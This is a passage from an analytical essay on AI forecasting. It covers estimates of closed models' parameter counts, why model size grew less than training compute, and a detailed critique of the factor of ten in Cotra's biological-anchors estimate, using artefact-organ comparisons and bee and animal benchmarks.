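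Li's work gives some reason to take the total parameter count seriously, although most of those parameters are inactive at any moment. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total size accounted for 67% of the variation in how many obscure facts a model could recall, and active size for only 41%. The inactive parameters evidently store knowledge, though a test of facts can't show whether they also help with reasoning. Li also cites studies that found a parameter holds roughly 2 to 3.6 bits of what the model has learned. That is within the range of estimates Carlsmith collected for a synapse, so treating one parameter as one synapse is less arbitrary than it looks.

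### How far to trust the estimates for closed models

Li's method tests models on facts they can't work out by reasoning, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened. A model must have stored such a fact to know it, and storage takes parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, removed the ambiguous ones, and tested 93 open-weight models of known size on the rest. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Li then used this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

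Small differences in score therefore become large differences in estimated size. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, but their estimated sizes differ by more than a trillion parameters. Li's 90% ranges are wide, at 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 to 11.2 trillion for Fable 5. When Li tested the method by leaving out one open model at a time and predicting its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. But only two of the models used to fit the line have more than about a trillion parameters, so the method is least reliable for the largest models, which are the ones people most want to know about.

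Li's estimates can also be too low for models that often decline to answer, because a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus series fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. The later versions decline to answer more often, and Li doesn't believe that the models shrank that much.

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) estimated minimum sizes instead. The test measures how often a model correctly predicts the next word after short fragments of texts that nearly every developer trains on, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. Larger models memorize more of these texts. Nikolić compared the results with those of 19 open models and concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters and GPT-5.4 at least 111 billion. Both minimums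 are compatible with Li's ranges for those models.

Nikolić goes further and suggests that OpenAI keeps its models under a strict size limit, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all got the same minimum size of 111 billion parameters. This seems too strong, because 111 billion is the size of one of the comparison models, and four open-weight models with between 397 billion and 1 trillion parameters got the same minimum. OpenAI's models could have more than doubled in size without changing the test result.

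A closed model could already be above 1% by computation, but on these figures it looks unlikely. If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, it would have to use about a fifth of them on each token to reach 1%, several times the share in the large open-weight models. If it has 15.1 trillion, the top of Li's range, it would need to use about 7%, which isn't much more than Ergo's 5%. The two studies don't cover newer closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whose sizes are unknown.

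### Why size has grown so much less than training

Large language models in 2020 were dense, meaning that they used every parameter on every token, and dense models kept growing for a while. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At five tokens a second, it does 0.4% of the computation of a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, four times as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro does.

After that, the largest open-weight models were mostly mixtures of experts. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, had 671 billion parameters. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, which reproduces DeepSeek's own comparison, lists 37 billion active parameters for V3.2, a later model of the same size. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. In December 2025, Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion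 parameters, 41 billion of them active. From GPT-3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, total parameters rose sixteenfold while active parameters fell by about 40%.

Training compute grew much faster. It is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens, so it is easy to compare across models whose developers disclosed both.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute relative to GPT-3 |
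|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | about 480 | about 9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 32 to 33 trillion | about 660 | about 30 |

The token count for V4-Pro comes from the online guide *DeepSeek V4*. These figures exclude post-training, the further training that turns a text-predicting model into a useful assistant.

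Most of the extra compute went into data. V4-Pro trained on more than 100 times as many tokens as GPT-3, after newer scaling laws had shown that developers of GPT-3's generation used too little data for the size of their models. If DeepSeek had spent the same compute in GPT-3's proportions, with under two tokens per parameter, V4-Pro would have had about 960 billion active parameters, almost exactly the 1% threshold. It would probably have been a worse model, and it would certainly have cost much more to run.

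Sparse design is another reason, and it mainly holds down the active count. Each expert layer of Ergo has 256 experts to choose from, and a token passes through eight of them plus one that every token uses, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Adding experts gives such a model more room to store knowledge but hardly changes the arithmetic per token. Between V3 and V4-Pro, DeepSeek raised the number of experts per layer from 256 to 384 and made each one 50% larger. Total parameters rose by a factor of 2.4, while active parameters rose by only about a third.

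Developers also pay to serve users, on every token that customers send or receive. Nikolić points out that the number of parameters largely determines how much computation and memory this takes, and therefore the price and speed. Some developers choose a model's size to suit particular hardware. Willison's *Mistral Large 2* quotes Mistral describing that 123-billion-parameter model from 2024 as "designed for single-node inference", meaning that it was small enough to run on one very expensive server.

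Sparse models have to keep all their experts in memory, so adding experts takes more memory even though it adds little computation. According to Mint, Ergo needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips when its parameters are compressed to about 4 bits each, and 16 chips at the full 16 bits. Developers have more reason to keep a model small if it writes out long chains of reasoning, because each answer then takes many more tokens. Training a smaller model for longer costs more upfront but makes each answer cheaper.

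Developers can also put more compute into a model without enlarging it. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported, citing a company statement, that Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by using far more computing power in the post-training of Kimi K3. The parameter counts did not change.

Active parameters may not stay at around 100 billion. DeepSeek and Mistral have raised theirs only slightly, but Moonshot's more than tripled between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, from 32 billion to 104 billion. Two more increases by the same factor would take Moonshot past a trillion.

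## Why the estimate adds a factor of ten

If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, the simplest guess is that an AI model also needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per subjective second. Cotra multiplies that guess by ten, in case the neural networks of 2020 got less out of each operation than brains do.

The adjustment could have gone the other way, because engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, so a designed system might need less computation than an evolved one. On the other hand, much of what living tissue does is still beyond human technology. For guidance, Open Philanthropy compared evolved and engineered solutions to the same problems, such as filtering blood or capturing sunlight. Scott Alexander's earlier review of the report, *Biological Anchors* (2022), credits the resulting table to Paul Christiano.

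Christiano concluded that what engineers build usually does worse than its biological counterpart, by a fairly consistent amount. Human artefacts typically need 2 to 3 orders of magnitude more energy or mass for the same performance, and manufacturing them costs a further 2 to 4 orders of magnitude more than growing the tissue.

### Machines and organs compared

| Artefact and counterpart | Basis of comparison | Artefact's result |
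|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine, kidney | Energy used | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart, heart | Energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel, leaf | Share of sunlight captured | 10 times better |
| Solar panel, plant | Payback period | 10,000 times worse |
| Fuel-making plant, liver | Payback period | 100 times worse |
| V100 chip, brain | FLOP/s per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
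| V100 chip, brain | Energy to manufacture | 10,000 times worse |
| Camera sensor, eye | Overall performance for the power used | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Robot, animal | Energy used to move | 100 times worse |

The payback period is how long a device must run to capture or store as much energy as it took to make.

The kidney comparison shows how rough the method is. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts, and a patient needs it for about 10 hours a week, or 6% of the time. Christiano puts its average power use at 170 watts. He didn't know how much energy kidneys use, so he guessed from their weight. They make up about 0.5% of the body, which runs on about 80 watts, so he estimated that they use half a watt. The machine therefore uses about 340 times as much energy as the organs it replaces.

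That probably overstates how much worse the machine is, because kidneys use much more energy for their weight than most of the body. If they used 5% of the body's energy, they would need 4 watts, and the machine would be only about 40 times worse.

Manufacturing costs are even harder to compare. A dialysis machine costs about $15,000 and can serve 15 people, so it costs about $1,000 per patient. Christiano converts money to energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which gives 20,000 kilowatt-hours per patient. A kidney weighs 150 grams and contains about 0.2 kilowatt-hours of food energy. That makes the machine 100,000 times worse than the kidney, which he reduces to about 10,000 because much of the machine's price pays for things like licensing. Energy is usually only a small part of a manufacturer's spending, and he accepts that the conversion may overstate evolution's advantage by up to a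 factor of ten.

The same conversion produces the poor result for solar panels, even though they capture sunlight somewhat better than leaves do. Large solar farms cost about $1 per watt, and $1 converts to 20 kilowatt-hours. A one-watt panel needs 20,000 hours of full sun to produce that much energy, or about 4,000 days at five hours of strong sun a day. The fastest-growing water plants, by comparison, double their mass in about half a day.

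For energy storage, Christiano compared the liver, which turns sugar into fat, with industrial equipment that turns electricity into liquefied gas. The equipment takes about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as its cost represents. He estimated 12 hours for the liver, based partly on what he called a wild guess that a fifth of the liver does this job.

Artificial hearts do better. One pump weighs 6 kilograms, while a whole human heart weighs 0.3 kilograms. But the pump draws well under 50 watts, compared with 2.5 watts for the heart, so it uses at most 20 times as much energy.

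The camera comparison uses an image sensor from 2003 that needed about ten times as much power as the eye, with a tenth of the eye's resolution in time and a hundredth of its precision. Multiplying these gives a gap of 10,000, but the eye doesn't achieve all its best figures at once. For example, it sees sharply only at the centre of the visual field, so Christiano lowered the gap somewhat. The figure for movement has the least evidence behind it. He had collected a few facts, such as the fact that one 20-kilogram robot arm lifts 5 kilograms while a 4-kilogram human arm lifts 20, but he hadn't turned them into an estimate of energy use.

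Several entries in the table also differ from his own calculations. He calculates a gap of about 1,000 for energy storage but enters 100, and about 100,000 for manufacturing the V100 but enters 10,000. These discrepancies are each a factor of ten, as large as the adjustment the survey is used to support, so they matter more than they would if the survey were only meant to show that biology is usually ahead.

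The median gap also depends on which rows are included. Three of them cover manufacturing or payback, which have little to do with how well a finished device works. Without those three, the median is about 60 times, below the 100 to 1,000 times that Christiano calls typical.

### The chip and the brain

The V100 is the only artefact in the table that runs neural networks. Christiano puts its performance in practice at 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on 300 watts, and he uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts for the brain. Matching the brain's arithmetic would take 20 V100s drawing 6,000 watts, or 300 times the brain's power.

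He then gives three reasons why 300 is too high.

- The V100 moves more data for each operation than a simulated brain would need. A chip with a better balance could do nearly ten times as much arithmetic.
- The V100 figure is for 16-bit numbers. The brain's operations probably need only 8 bits, which he counts as a factor of four.
- He considers 10¹⁵ FLOP/s an aggressive estimate for the brain. His own range is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

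The first two corrections, applied in full, would shrink the gap to about eight times, and adding the third could close it. Christiano makes a smaller correction, of about ten times overall. His best guess is that silicon is about 30 times less energy-efficient than the brain, and that the other factor of ten comes from organising computation to be easier to program.

The chip does worst on manufacturing. He estimates that making a brain takes about 2 kilowatt-hours, mostly the food energy in its fat and protein. He converts the price of twenty V100s, at a guessed $3,000 each, to 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, about 600,000 times as much. He thinks this overstates the gap by about a factor of ten.

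### From several hundred to ten

Cotra used a model of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, whereas an adjustment of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude would have given 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸. In the report she calls her adjustment a "relatively modest constant factor", based on qualitative considerations about how sophisticated the networks of 2020 seemed. According to *Biological Anchors*, she combined Christiano's table with a comparison between existing AI systems and animals of similar computing power, and decided on a penalty of one order of magnitude. The table therefore informed her judgement, but she did not calculate the tenfold factor from it.

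In 2026 David Schneider-Joseph, commenting on *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quoted Cotra as estimating "~2.5 OOM worse [than the brain], +/- 1 OOM", where OOM stands for order of magnitude. This figure can't be the adjustment to model size, which is one order of magnitude. It matches the middle of Christiano's range for artefacts in general, and the examples quoted with it, including dialysis machines and solar panels, come from his table. Using it as the size adjustment would give a model about 30 times larger than Cotra's central estimate.

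The factor of ten can be derived from energy use, although nothing suggests that Cotra derived it this way. The energy a system needs for a task is the number of operations times the energy per operation. If AI follows the general pattern and uses 300 times as much energy as the brain for the same task, and its chip uses 30 times as much energy per operation, then it must perform ten times as many operations.

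This gives exactly the right answer, but small changes to the inputs give quite different ones.

| Overall energy gap | Gap per operation | Extra operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 times |
| 300 | 30 | 10 times |
| 60 | 30 | 2 times |
| 100 | 100 | none |

All these inputs are within Christiano's ranges except the 60, which is the median of his rows on performance. So his table is compatible with any factor from 1 to 100, even if AI follows the pattern of the other artefacts.

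The factor of ten applies only to computation, so Cotra estimated the number of parameters separately. She estimated that a typical network does 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and that a transformative model would need to run 0.1 to 10 times a second to keep up with a person. She based the second range on how often synapses fire, how fast people read and speak, and how quickly they react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, so a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

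Cotra's transformative model therefore has about as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but does ten times as much computation as the brain. A reader who combines the factor of ten with Karnofsky's "1%", which is on the parameter scale, will conclude that models had to grow more than a thousandfold. Cotra's central estimate was about 1,700 times GPT-3 in parameters and about 5,700 times in computation.

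### Energy and operations

The most direct problem with the table is that most rows give the energy a device uses or the cost of making it, while Cotra needed to know how many operations a network must do to match a brain at a task. A kidney or a solar panel doesn't perform operations at all.

For the V100 row, Christiano assumes that the brain's work amounts to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and asks how much power a chip needs to do that much arithmetic. The comparison doesn't depend on how good the chip's software is.

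Nvidia rates its H100 chip, released in 2022, at nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic on 700 watts. At its peak, the chip does as much arithmetic as Cotra's central estimate for the brain, but uses 35 times as much power. A network moved from a V100 to an H100 uses less energy but does the same number of operations, so the gain in energy efficiency doesn't affect the factor of ten.

In defence of the table, energy is a reasonable measure of overall quality, since evolution and engineering both favour designs that use less of it. Someone with no direct evidence about algorithms might reasonably expect AI to lag biology by about as much as other technologies do, and then subtract the part due to hardware. But this only works if the gap is similar across fields.

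Christiano's notes on history don't fit well with the argument that the gap between evolved and engineered designs should be similar across fields. Evolution and engineering are both ways of searching for good designs. If both are far from the best possible design, the gap between them might depend mostly on how thoroughly each has searched, and much less on whether the product is a heart or an eye. Progress should then also happen at a similar rate across fields. But Christiano estimates that chips improved about tenfold in energy efficiency every five years. Solar panels took about half a century to become a hundred times cheaper, and he found little improvement in image sensors between 2003 and 2008.

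Alexander noticed the same weakness. He noted that the estimates span five orders of magnitude, and that solar power was several orders of magnitude behind nature a few decades ago and may be ahead a few decades from now. He still found the table useful because it suggested that nature's lead is usually finite and often only a few orders of magnitude. This is better evidence for a wide range of possible sizes for a transformative model than for any particular number in the middle.

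The sample is also biased towards small gaps. Christiano observed that a machine a hundred times less efficient than an organ would often be useless as a replacement, so nobody builds one and there is nothing to compare. He left out most of what the liver does because biologists don't understand it well enough to copy it. The brain may be more like the liver than the kidneys in this respect.

On other tasks, machines need far less computation than the brain. A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers faster than almost anyone, using a tiny fraction of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the factor for arithmetic is far below one. A single factor for the whole brain has to average over tasks like this and tasks that no machine could do in 2020.

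### Whether the table describes 2020

Schneider-Joseph objected that most of the examples had little to do with the state of machine-learning algorithms in 2020 and would have led to a very similar estimate 20 years earlier or later. Alexander repeated the comment in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether he and others had missed this.

Taken literally, the claim about 20 years is wrong for some rows, and a table drawn up in 2000 would have made engineers look considerably worse. In that year a Celeron, an inexpensive processor for home computers, delivered about 500 million FLOP/s on 20 watts. The brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the same power, was 2 million times as efficient. By the time of the V100, it was 300 times as efficient. The price per pixel of digital cameras has improved by about as much. A one-megapixel camera cost $10,000 in 1991, and a phone camera with ten times as many pixels now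 costs about $15.

The inference still fails. The chip row improved because manufacturers made better chips. Over the same two decades, researchers went from networks that could barely recognise handwriting to GPT-3, but no row in the table measures that change. Christiano could have written the same table in 2020 even if nobody had invented any of the techniques behind modern AI.

Cotra's estimate is for the techniques of 2020, and she reduces the computation needed for training with each later year. If the factor describes how engineers compare with evolution in general, there is no particular reason to start those reductions in 2020. Someone who applied the same factor to the techniques of 2010 would have ten more years of progress to subtract and would expect transformative AI sooner.

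The best reply is that, besides using the table, Cotra compared the AI systems of the time with animals, and those comparisons do depend on the algorithms of 2020. This is a fair defence of her method, but it makes the estimate rest nearly entirely on the animal comparisons. The table is then only a starting point, to be abandoned as soon as there is direct evidence about what networks of a given size can do.

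Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong, rejects even the comparison with the brain that the estimate starts from. He argues, as *Biological Anchors* summarises it, that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips clearly use energy in completely different ways. He expects that they use computation in equally different ways, and that comparing computation only seems more reasonable because nobody understands how either would use it. Telescopes and eyes both form images with lenses, but they differ by so many orders of magnitude that the size of one is no guide to the other's.

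Karnofsky replied that computation has a better record than power use as a basis for forecasting AI. AI systems improve fairly steadily as they use more computation, and they began to succeed at vision and speech when their computation came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He would have been interested in a forecast based on power use if it had shown the same pattern. He also took Yudkowsky to expect software well over 100 times as efficient as the human brain, and said he wouldn't bet on that.

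Karnofsky's reply persuasively defends using the brain's computation as a rough guide, but it gives little support for the factor of ten. There could be a steady relationship between computation and performance whether a model needed a tenth of the brain's computation to match human performance or a hundred times as much.

### How good the brain's design is

The size of the factor also depends on how efficient the brain is. If the brain wastes most of its computation, a well-designed network could match its performance with far less. If the brain's design is close to the best possible, a factor below one is unlikely, and the networks of 2020 could have been much less efficient than the brain.

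In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is near the practical limits of physics. He separates several kinds of efficiency, including operations per unit of energy, operations per unit of volume, and the number of steps a circuit takes to do a simple task. He wanted to know what happens after AI matches the brain. If the brain were six orders of magnitude short of the limits, hardware could keep improving by that much past parity, which might take two decades at the usual pace. If the brain is already close to them, he concludes, reaching parity would use up most of the available improvement.

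Cannell's conclusion about energy is compatible with almost any value of the factor, because a brain could use the least possible energy on each operation and still perform a thousand unnecessary ones. His claim about circuits is more relevant, since a better design can't save many steps if a circuit already takes close to the minimum number. But he applies that claim to simple, low-level tasks, and he doesn't directly address how good the brain's learned software is, which matters most for Cotra's estimate.

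Jesse Hoogland disagrees in the post *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers*. A comment on the post cites a paper that put computer hardware at about 100 billion FLOP/s per watt in 2020. Whether brains are much more efficient than that depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power one accepts.

| Brain's FLOP/s | Brain's FLOP/s per watt | Brain's advantage over 2020 hardware |
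|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 500 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 50,000 times |

Hoogland's title is about right at the low end of Carlsmith's range and badly wrong at the high end. Much of the apparent disagreement with Cannell may come from uncertainty about how many operations the brain performs, which neither of them can measure.

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano compares how brains and chips move information, which avoids the problem because it doesn't start from FLOP/s. He assumes that neurons spike about once a second and that each spike carries about 10 bits. From this he estimates that the brain moves about 10¹¹ bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ bytes a second over long distances. A V100 moves 10¹² bytes a second to and from its memory, and 3 × 10¹¹ to and from other chips.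 That is about 10 times as much as the brain at short range and 300 times as much at long range.

Computation is less useful when data can't reach it quickly, so he also concluded that a machine that moves data much faster than the brain might match the brain's overall performance even if it did less arithmetic. He considered this argument rough because engineers have changed the balance between arithmetic and communication over the years, and the ratio for older processors would give a very low estimate for the brain.

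Christiano doubted, however, that a machine could match people at everything with a tiny fraction of the brain's computation. People do so many different things that the brain probably does at least one of them with a method that uses much of its capacity and is within a factor of 10 or 100 of the best possible. Similarly, computers from the 1960s were far worse than modern ones, but some of their programs, such as those for sorting lists, were already close to optimal. If he is right, a model that matches people at everything needs at least 1% to 10% of the brain's computation. This minimum might not apply to a model that only has to transform the economy, because it could avoid the tasks brains do best.

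It is harder to set an upper limit on the factor, because the brain may have an advantage that nobody has identified. Christiano based one limit on ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. Carlsmith estimated that the brain uses at most 10²⁰ molecules of ATP a second. Christiano would be extremely surprised if the brain got more useful computation from one molecule than engineers get from one FLOP, so he was very confident that 10²⁰ FLOP/s would be enough. That limit is 10,000 times Cotra's figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

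The brain could also have an unknown advantage in how it learns. People need far less practice than AlphaStar did to get good at a video game. But slower learning mainly increases the amount of training data needed, which Cotra estimates separately. It is a reason for a larger model only if extra size makes up for the worse learning method, and comparing chips with brains can't show whether it does.

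## What comparisons with animal brains show about the factor

Comparisons with animals can test the factor of ten before any machine matches people. AI Impacts estimates that a honeybee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. Cotra counts roughly one FLOP/s per synapse, so a bee's brain does about 10⁹ FLOP/s. If machines need ten times a brain's computation, a model should need about 10¹⁰ FLOP per subjective second to match a bee, and one that uses 10⁹ should do somewhat worse. If the smaller model does just as well as the bee, the factor is closer to one.

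According to *Biological Anchors*, Cotra herself judged that AlphaStar used about as much computation as a honeybee and was about equally impressive. Taken at face value, this suggests a factor of one, because with a factor of ten AlphaStar should have been less impressive than the bee. Alexander asked what the two were supposed to be impressive at, since one wins video games and the other stings people. The objection is fair, because neither can do the other's task and the comparison therefore depends on how highly one rates each skill.

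Cotra also wrote that, if her framework was right, the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She thought this was not obviously inconsistent with the facts. She estimates a mouse brain at about 10¹² FLOP/s. GPT-3 uses slightly more than that at reading pace, but after dividing by ten, its figure is about a sixth of the mouse's. This comparison is hard to test because GPT-3's tasks, such as writing essays, are so different from finding food and avoiding predators.

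She did suggest that learning an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does would make a cleaner test. She guessed that this takes at least a tenth of the computation of a mouse's brain, even if artificial networks are as well designed as brains. She also estimated that training such a model would cost about $200 million in 2020, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

### What a very large error would look like

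Cotra thought the comparison with animals could at least rule out very large errors in her estimate. If training a transformative model took ten orders of magnitude more computation than she estimated, the models of 2020 should have been far less capable than fruit flies, whose brains are about a hundredth the size of a bee's. If it took ten orders of magnitude less, they should have been as capable as primates or large birds. Neither seemed true to her. She confirmed to a reader that the argument assumes her estimates of how the computation needed for training grows with model size.

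On those estimates, training compute grows as model size to the power of 1.8, so an error of ten orders of magnitude in training compute corresponds to an error of about 5.6 orders in model size, or a factor of roughly 400,000. The argument is reasonable for catching errors that big, but it can't show whether the factor is one, ten or a hundred.

### Bees and an image classifier

Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy who posted on LessWrong as guicost, tried to make the comparison more exact by finding a task that both bees and neural networks had been tested on. Shor chose few-shot image classification, sorting new pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. This task is relevant to the ability that matters most in Cotra's argument, learning new tasks quickly.

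The bee results come from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee entered a maze, saw a sample picture, and then chose among four others, which showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. A tube beside the matching picture led to sugar solution. The bees practised for three days, with about 80 rewarded visits each, on pictures that matched the sample exactly. In the test, the right picture was in the same category as the sample but not identical to it. The bees chose it about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

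The bees did no better with exact matches, so Shor suspected that their eyesight was limiting their performance. From where they made their choice, each picture would have looked about as sharp as a 20-by-20-pixel image.

The machine in Shor's comparison was a network that Lee and colleagues described in 2019. It sorted small photographs into five categories after seeing one example of each category.

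| | Honeybee | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Categories to choose from | 4 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 72.8% |
| Sharpness of the pictures, in pixels | about 20 × 20 | 32 × 32 |
| FLOP per picture | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁷ |

Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five categories. Other networks reached about 90%, but Shor deliberately picked the one closest to the bees. That network still did better than the bees, using a thousandth of the computation.

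The bee's figure is much less certain than the network's. Shor applied Carlsmith's method to a brain with a million neurons and a billion synapses, and got 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He counted only a third of that total, because about a third of a bee's neurons are in the mushroom bodies, which he understood to handle most of its seeing and learning. He then multiplied by five seconds per decision. The five seconds was a guess, since the published experiment implies only that a visit lasted less than about 30 seconds.

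If a bee decides in half a second, its estimated computation falls from 1,000 times the network's to 100 times. If we also use Carlsmith's lowest figures for neurons and synapses, the estimate falls to less than twice the network's. With his highest figures and five seconds per decision, it rises to about 90,000 times.

Shor had expected the comparison to favor the bees. If the result applied directly to people, a transformative model would need a thousandth of the brain's computation, whereas Cotra assumed it would need ten times the brain's computation. Using the lower figure in Cotra's forecast moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2035, though Shor recommended moving it only to 2045.

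Shor also concluded that the study broadly supported Cotra's method, because a gap of 1,000 is comparable to the uncertainty about how much computation brains do. That seems generous. The result gives the method some support, since bees and networks didn't differ by ten orders of magnitude, but it is still four orders of magnitude away from the factor of ten.

### Why the comparison favours the machine

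Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, liked the study but thought it was biased towards the network. A model built for one task should be more efficient at it than an animal that must do many. Bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth, and Shah expected them to cope better than the network with unfamiliar kinds of images, such as stylised drawings. A bee may also know the right answer but fly to the wrong tube because it wants to do something else. It might, for example, recognise 90% of the pictures but land correctly only 60% of the time.

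Shah therefore reduced the gap by a factor of about 50 and guessed that a transformative model would need 20 times less computation than the human brain. This would be about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per subjective second, or 200 times less than Cotra's central estimate. Shah called it a wild guess and did not derive the 50 from a calculation. Shah reasoned that a transformative model would also be more specialised than a person, but much less specialised than an image classifier.

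Another reader objected that probably only a small part of the bee's visual system does the classifying. For people, Carlsmith guessed that 0.3% to 10% of the visual cortex does work comparable to an image classifier's. If the same shares apply to a bee's mushroom bodies, the bee uses between 3 and 100 times as much computation as the network, a range that includes Shah's figure of 20. But the network could have been more efficient too. A commenter pointed out that engineers can cut the computation in such networks by at least a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy, for example by using less precise numbers.

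Accuracy also leaves out the bees' most impressive feat, which was working out for themselves how to match by category after practising only exact matching. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, had trained their network for the task it was tested on. Shor thought the bees were the better learners overall. Someone who cares mainly about fast learning, as Cotra did, could reasonably give the network's win less weight.

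The bee may also use the five seconds to gather information. In 2025 the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* described a model of bee vision in which the insect's movements in flight shape the signals that reach its brain and make patterns easier to recognise. The classifier, by contrast, gets its whole picture at once. Treating all of the bee's computation during those five seconds as computation needed to classify one still image makes the bee look less efficient than it is.

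### Cannell's eight brains and nine networks

In 2022, Jacob Cannell compared eight biological networks, from a roundworm's nervous system to the human brain, with nine artificial ones, including GPT-3. He estimated the total computation each brain does while it matures and compared it with the training compute of the artificial networks. He argued that this total predicts a network's capability better than any other simple measure. On this view, a small network that trains for a long time can match a large one that trains briefly.

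He ranked the systems by judgement, not by measuring their ability, and admitted that direct comparison is mostly meaningless for systems that specialise in different things. Still, he gave rough animal equivalents for several of them. He expected most people to rank DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing network, near a honeybee or perhaps a lizard, and VPT, which plays Minecraft, near a cat. He placed the vision network in OpenAI's CLIP somewhere between an owl monkey's visual cortex and a person's.

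The comparison depends heavily on how much computation a synapse does. Cannell assumes about 100 operations per synapse per second, roughly a hundred times as many as Cotra.

| Artificial network | Animal equivalent | Network's compute relative to the animal's, by Cannell's count | At one operation per synapse per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Honeybee | 0.04 times | 4 times |
| CLIP vision network | Owl monkey's visual cortex | about equal | 100 times |
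| VPT | Cat | 25 times | 2,500 times |

The machines are about as efficient as the animals on average by Cannell's count, though individual pairs differ by up to 25 times in either direction. Cotra's count makes every machine in the table less efficient than its animal. The same three judgements about ability can therefore support a factor of about one or about a hundred, depending on which count is used.

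The judgements are also shaky. Cannell thought that a raven's brain immersed in Minecraft probably couldn't learn to make diamond tools, as VPT does, without a lot of help. But VPT learned by imitating recordings of people before it practised on its own, and he acknowledged that this is "cheating" in a sense.

His table measures training, so it can't directly test a factor for computation per second, but it does raise a problem for the factor. If a smaller network can make up for its size by training longer, no single factor gives the size needed to match an animal, because that size depends on how long the network trains. Cotra's estimate would then hold only for networks trained on about as much data, relative to their size, as her formula assumes.

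### Measuring models in bees

A humorous LessWrong post proposed the "beepower", a unit equal to a billion parameters, because a bee has about a billion synapses in its mushroom bodies. GPT-3 has 175 beepower, about as much as a hedgehog or a quail. A commenter added that the human neocortex has about 140 trillion synapses, or 140,000 beepower.

The bee is an imprecise unit because its synapse count is uncertain. The post multiplies the 140,000 neurons in the mushroom bodies by 7,000 synapses each, a figure taken from human brains. The estimate that Shor used, a billion synapses for the bee's whole brain, works out to only 1,000 per neuron. At that rate, the mushroom bodies have about 140 million synapses, and GPT-3 is equivalent to 1,250 bees.

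One reader of the post wrote that, judging by what models could do, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) seemed roughly 10 to 100 times more efficient per parameter than the human brain is per synapse, at least when developers trained them for "ridiculously long". Another reader replied that the number of parameters matters little by itself and that training compute is the better guide, which is also Cannell's position.

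A transformer can need fewer parameters than a brain has synapses without needing less computation. At reading pace, a network like GPT-3 does about 10 FLOP per second per parameter, against about one per synapse by Cotra's count. If a transformer needs a tenth as many parameters as a brain has synapses, it does about as much computation as the brain, and if it needs a hundredth as many, it does about a tenth as much. The reader's impression therefore implies a factor between 0.1 and 1, well below Cotra's ten. But it is only an impression, mostly of how well models handle language. Another commenter thought that GPT-3 already did its own job at or above the human level, but that human brains also do other things.

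### Matching everything a bee does

All these comparisons start with something a machine can already do and then find an animal to compare it with. But the animal uses the same brain for all its other behaviour. Bees can learn to recognise human faces and tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's, and they also fly, navigate and build combs. Comparing a single skill makes the machine look efficient, while comparing everything the animal does with everything a narrow machine does makes the machine look inefficient.

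One of Shor's readers suggested a better test, which is to ask how much of a bee's behaviour engineers could reproduce by combining many different networks, say in a drone that acts like a bee. As a rough estimate from Shor's figures, the image classifier would use about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, so the bee's 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s would be enough for about 65 networks of that size. The factor for bees would be about one if 65 networks could do everything a bee does, and about ten, which is Cotra's figure, if it took 650.

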